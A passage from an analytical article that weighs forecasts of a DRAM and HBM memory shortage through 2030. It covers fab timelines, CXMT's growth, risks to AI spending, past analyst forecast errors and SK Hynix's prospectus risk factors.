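Several new memory chip projects are due around 2028. SK Hynix's first Yongin fab is due to ship its first wafers in late 2027. Micron's first new fab in Boise, Idaho, is due to produce its first wafers in 2027, and Micron plans to finish a second one there around the end of 2028, 张 reported. Equipment is due to start moving into Micron's new Hiroshima factory in the second half of 2028. Samsung has brought forward an HBM plant in Onyang by about a year, to June 2028. It also plans to more than double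 its shipments of HBM4 and HBM4E in 2027.

But a fab that opens in late 2028 adds little to that year's supply. Mehrotra said it takes three to four years from breaking ground to the first wafers, and output then has to build up. Of the new wafer fabs at SK Hynix and Micron, only the first ones in Yongin and Boise can add much supply in 2028. Hiroshima, the second Boise fab and SK Hynix's Y2 will matter more in 2029 and 2030, and Micron's first fab in New York starts production in 2030. The building plans are therefore stronger evidence against a shortage through 2030 than for a glut in 2028. According to Chiang, Sigmaintell expects the memory market to grow through 2028 and possibly shrink in 2029, which fits this timing.

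Memory makers could also spend far more than they do now. SK hynix told investors that it aims to spend a mid-30% share of its sales on capital expenditure, averaged over three years. Its sales in the third quarter of 2026 were 104.6 trillion won, or about 418 trillion a year at that rate. Spending 35% of that would come to 146 trillion won, roughly three times what the company plans to spend in 2026. It probably couldn't find enough sites and machines to spend that much quickly, but with such a target, sales from a long boom can fund the new capacity that ends the shortage.

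### How much can Chinese makers add?

Goldman attributes much of the easing it expects in 2028 to CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker. The bank assumes CXMT's output, measured in bits, will grow by 48% in 2026, 36% in 2027 and 32% in 2028. Output in 2028 would then be about 2.7 times that of 2025.

CXMT starts from a small base, though. If it made a tenth of the world's DRAM bits in 2027, growth of 32% would add 3.2% to world supply in 2028. That could close most of a 5% gap if demand did not grow, but demand for memory usually grows much faster than 3% a year. Goldman's forecast also depends on the three large makers continuing to expand and on demand from phone and computer makers weakening.

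The effect on Kwak's own customers would be smaller. Goldman expects CXMT to start selling older generations of HBM in 2027 and to have only 6% of the HBM market in 2028. A company building Nvidia's newest systems can't use those chips. Samsung is a more immediate competitor. Its share of HBM revenue rose from 21% in the first quarter of 2026 to 33% in the second, while SK Hynix's fell from 58% to 50%, according to Counterpoint figures that 张 cited.

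Apple is reportedly interested in Chinese memory suppliers. If it bought from CXMT, it would need less from Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron, leaving more for other customers, but the total supply would not grow unless CXMT increased production to fill Apple's orders. Buying from CXMT would also be risky. According to SK Hynix's prospectus, the US Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using semiconductors from Chinese companies could violate export controls. Apple has since signed a long-term DRAM contract with Samsung, so it doesn't seem to be counting on Chinese suppliers.

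### What could slow AI spending?

The shortage could end even if AI spending doesn't fall. Suppose that at the end of 2027 customers want 100 units of DRAM, 60 of them for servers, and makers supply 95. Over the next year, supply grows by 20%, to 114 units, while demand from everything other than servers stays flat.

| Growth in server demand | Total demand | Supply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 118 | 114 | 4 units short |
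| 15% | 109 | 114 | 5 units too many |

In the second case, the market has a surplus even though cloud companies buy 15% more memory than the year before. This is the main weakness of any forecast that relies on AI demand staying strong, because demand has to keep growing about as fast as supply to avoid a surplus.

Construction delays could cause that kind of slowdown. Morgan Stanley moved its forecast for about 5 gigawatts of American data-centre projects from 2028 to 2029. It now expects the world to add only 9% more data-centre capacity in 2028 than in 2027, and the United States to add 4% less. However, delayed data centres still need memory when they open, so the delay would make 2028 easier for buyers and 2029 harder, which is closer to Kwak's timetable than the phrase "2028 profit cliff" suggests.

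Financing is a more serious threat, because a company that runs out of money cancels its order. Tan doubted in July that AI companies could keep spending at this rate, since it was unclear how they would earn money from AI and they were relying more on debt and new shares. Bank of America disagreed, saying that capital was still easy to get and that the roughly $244 billion leading hyperscalers had raised in 2026 mostly reflected a choice about how to manage their balance sheets. But Bank of America was one of the four lead banks on the SK Hynix listing, so it had an interest in being optimistic. Events since then have supported Tan's view more, especially OpenAI's revenue shortfall in the fourth quarter.

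The shortage makes financing harder. Zafar reported that UBS expected $992 billion in memory revenue in 2026, and that hyperscalers were returning to the capital markets to fund their projects because of the cost of memory. If lenders become more cautious, very high memory prices could reduce demand even among the richest buyers.

TrendForce couldn't yet tell how much demand American policy on data centres might remove, or how far international tensions might limit where advanced chips can be shipped and who can rent computing power. BNP Paribas had similar worries on 24 November, when it cut its target price for Micron from $1,700 to $775 because it saw growing risks to hyperscalers' plans for 2028.

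The Bank of Korea estimates that a slowdown could cost South Korea up to $100 billion in exports. That would be up to about a tenth of the more than $1 trillion of goods that Ganglani reported the country was on track to export in 2026. The estimate is for a scenario in which American companies cut their spending, and the bank doesn't say how likely that is. The estimate also doesn't show how many fewer chips customers would buy, because much of the loss could come from lower prices.

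### How the memory makers reply

Mehrotra argues that AI has changed the industry too much for past cycles to be a guide. HBM's share of the industry's output in bits has risen from 1% or 2% in 2023 to more than 10%, and HBM now uses more than 20% of all wafers. These figures support the claim that supply will grow slowly, but not that demand will keep growing. If AI companies bought less HBM, the wafers freed for ordinary DRAM would deepen the glut.

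Micron's orders are better evidence. The company has sold 75% of its 2027 output. It now has 26 long-term agreements with $32 billion in prepayments and other financial commitments, up from 16 agreements and $22 billion earlier in the autumn. Customers want more memory over the next five years than Micron can promise them, and some are already negotiating to extend their agreements to 2030 or later.

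Goldman tested such agreements and found that customers would have little financial reason to break them unless ordinary DRAM prices fell 32% to 54% below its forecast. That supports Mehrotra's view that customers won't readily abandon them. But contracts that survive a downturn protect the seller's income without keeping memory scarce, because customers can honour them in full and still have far more memory than they need.

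Dell, which buys memory for its computers and servers, also said it saw nothing to suggest "price declines", according to Rißka in *Analysten vs. Hersteller*. A buyer has less reason than a seller to talk up memory prices, though Dell benefits if its customers buy now instead of waiting for prices to fall.

### How good have past forecasts been?

The last two booms ended quickly. Cloud companies bought heavily in 2017 and 2018, then cut back and used up the chips they had in stock. SK Hynix's operating profit fell from 20.8 trillion won in 2018 to 2.7 trillion in 2019. The next boom lasted only from 2021 to mid-2022. The current shortage began in earnest in autumn 2025. If it continues through 2030, it will have lasted more than five years, far longer than either boom.

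Analysts have made some serious mistakes by relying on that history, although it makes a shortage through 2030 seem unlikely at first. Morgan Stanley warned of weak DRAM demand and too much HBM in "Winter Looms", a report published on 15 September 2024. It cut its target price for SK Hynix from 260,000 won to 120,000, according to The Korea Times (2025). The company then reported record earnings, and Morgan Stanley revised parts of the report several times. On the eve of the Nasdaq listing, the shares cost 18 times the bank's reduced target.

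Goldman made an equally large mistake in July 2025, when it predicted that in 2026 HBM prices would fall by 10% and SK Hynix would make an operating profit of 37 trillion won. The company earned slightly more than that in the first quarter alone, and about 181 trillion won in the first nine months. Goldman had expected HBM supply to grow faster than demand and Samsung to compete harder on price. Its new forecast for 2028 also relies on supply catching up, though there is now more actual construction to support it.

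Shawn Kim, who leads Morgan Stanley's technology research in Europe and Asia, has a better record than "Winter Looms" suggests. Korean investors call Kim the grim reaper of Korean chips. A 2017 report warned of a memory oversupply, and Kim published "Memory, Winter Is Coming" in August 2021, before the long downturn. Chinese and Korean accounts praise the 2021 report's timing, but a customer who stopped buying then would have waited about a year for the significant fall in prices, which SK hynix dates to the third quarter of 2022.

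Kim's warnings in July 2026 have been partly right so far. Kim pointed out that companies that assemble memory products held about 13 weeks of NAND stock, close to the pandemic peak of 15, and NAND prices have since weakened. Kim also expected memory contract prices to peak in the fourth quarter, which looks too early for DRAM if TrendForce is right about further rises in 2027. Joseph Moore, who covers American chip companies for the same bank, thought the DRAM shortage could last until 2028. Moore was watching the spending plans of American cloud companies, and Kim distributors in Asia, where falling demand tends to show up first.

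Long-term forecasts can also change within weeks. On 6 August Kim kept the 2.6 million won target for SK Hynix shares, according to 김 (2026), in *모건스탠리 "메모리주 가파른 조정 끝났다"⋯하닉 목표가 260만원 유지*. Three months later Kim lowered the profit assumptions for every year from 2029 to 2035. Rißka pointed out that TrendForce raised some of its price forecasts by up to 50% in February 2026, only 27 days after publishing them, and asked why anyone should then trust a forecast for the second half of 2028. It is fair to ask the same about forecasts for 2030.

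SK Hynix's short-term forecasts have held up well. In October 2025, when its managers had already seen the orders for 2026, the company said its DRAM and NAND were virtually sold out for that year. If anything, this understated what followed.

Memory makers have much less to go on when they forecast several years ahead. When new fabs opened into weak demand in past cycles, the makers must have misjudged that demand about three or four years earlier, roughly as far ahead as 2030 is from July 2026. The opposite mistake, underestimating demand, is more recent. SK Hynix spent only 8.3 trillion won on property and equipment in 2023, compared with 27.5 trillion in 2025. Its losses may have left it little choice, but the spending doesn't suggest that its managers saw the boom coming.

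### What did Kwak have to gain?

Kwak's company profits when people believe memory will stay scarce, because buyers then sign longer contracts and accept higher prices, and investors pay more for its shares. SK Hynix priced its share offering before the interview, but a strong first day of trading still helps if it wants to sell more later. The forecast also helps the company ask governments for quicker permits, power and water.

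But warning of a long shortage also has drawbacks for SK Hynix. It encourages Samsung, Micron and CXMT to add capacity, so a seller that cared only about high prices might prefer its rivals to fear a glut. It gives customers a reason to redesign their products to use less memory. It also attracts legal scrutiny. Buyers of products containing ordinary DRAM filed an antitrust suit in California on 25 June 2026, and SK Hynix warned in its prospectus that shortages could lead to government inquiries into its prices and capacity decisions.

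Kwak gains if people believe his forecasts, which is a good reason to discount the one for 2030 more heavily than the one for 2027. The company had real orders for 2027, and outsiders with different interests now broadly agree that DRAM will be very tight that year. Its evidence for 2030 was some five-year agreements and its own unpublished analysis. Other memory makers' support doesn't add much, since they also gain if people expect a shortage.

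### What the prospectus warned about

The risk factors in SK Hynix's prospectus show which assumptions the company knew its forecast depended on. They list almost everything that could go wrong and give no probabilities, so they are not a second forecast.

The prospectus says large technology companies might "reduce, delay or reprioritize" their spending because of the economy, doubts about returns or a sudden correction after heavy investment. It names Google's TurboQuant as an example of technology that could change how much memory AI needs. It also says memory prices are expected to keep declining over the long run, regardless of the cycle. Kwak mentioned none of this in the remarks Reuters and Bloomberg quoted. These are the same risks that Goldman, Morgan Stanley and TrendForce worried about in November.

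SK Hynix also depends on very few buyers. Its two largest customers brought in 27% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and a single customer brought in 24% in 2025. If one of them cut its orders, SK Hynix could have spare capacity even while the rest of the industry faced a shortage. SK Hynix shares surged on 24 November after Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, partly because his return made Nvidia less likely to change its HBM purchases.

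The prospectus also describes contracts with less confidence than Kwak did. It says the company and its customers "typically" agree quantities and prices at the time of purchase, and that key customers may cut, delay or cancel their orders. This description was already becoming outdated by the end of July, when the company had announced ten long-term agreements with deposits. SK Hynix keeps nearly half of its capacity outside those agreements, and the description probably still applies to much of it.

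SK Hynix can delay or drop its investment plans, which could make the shortage last longer. The company would be most likely to do so when prices were falling, so the new supply that analysts expect to end the shortage may arrive more slowly once the shortage starts to ease.
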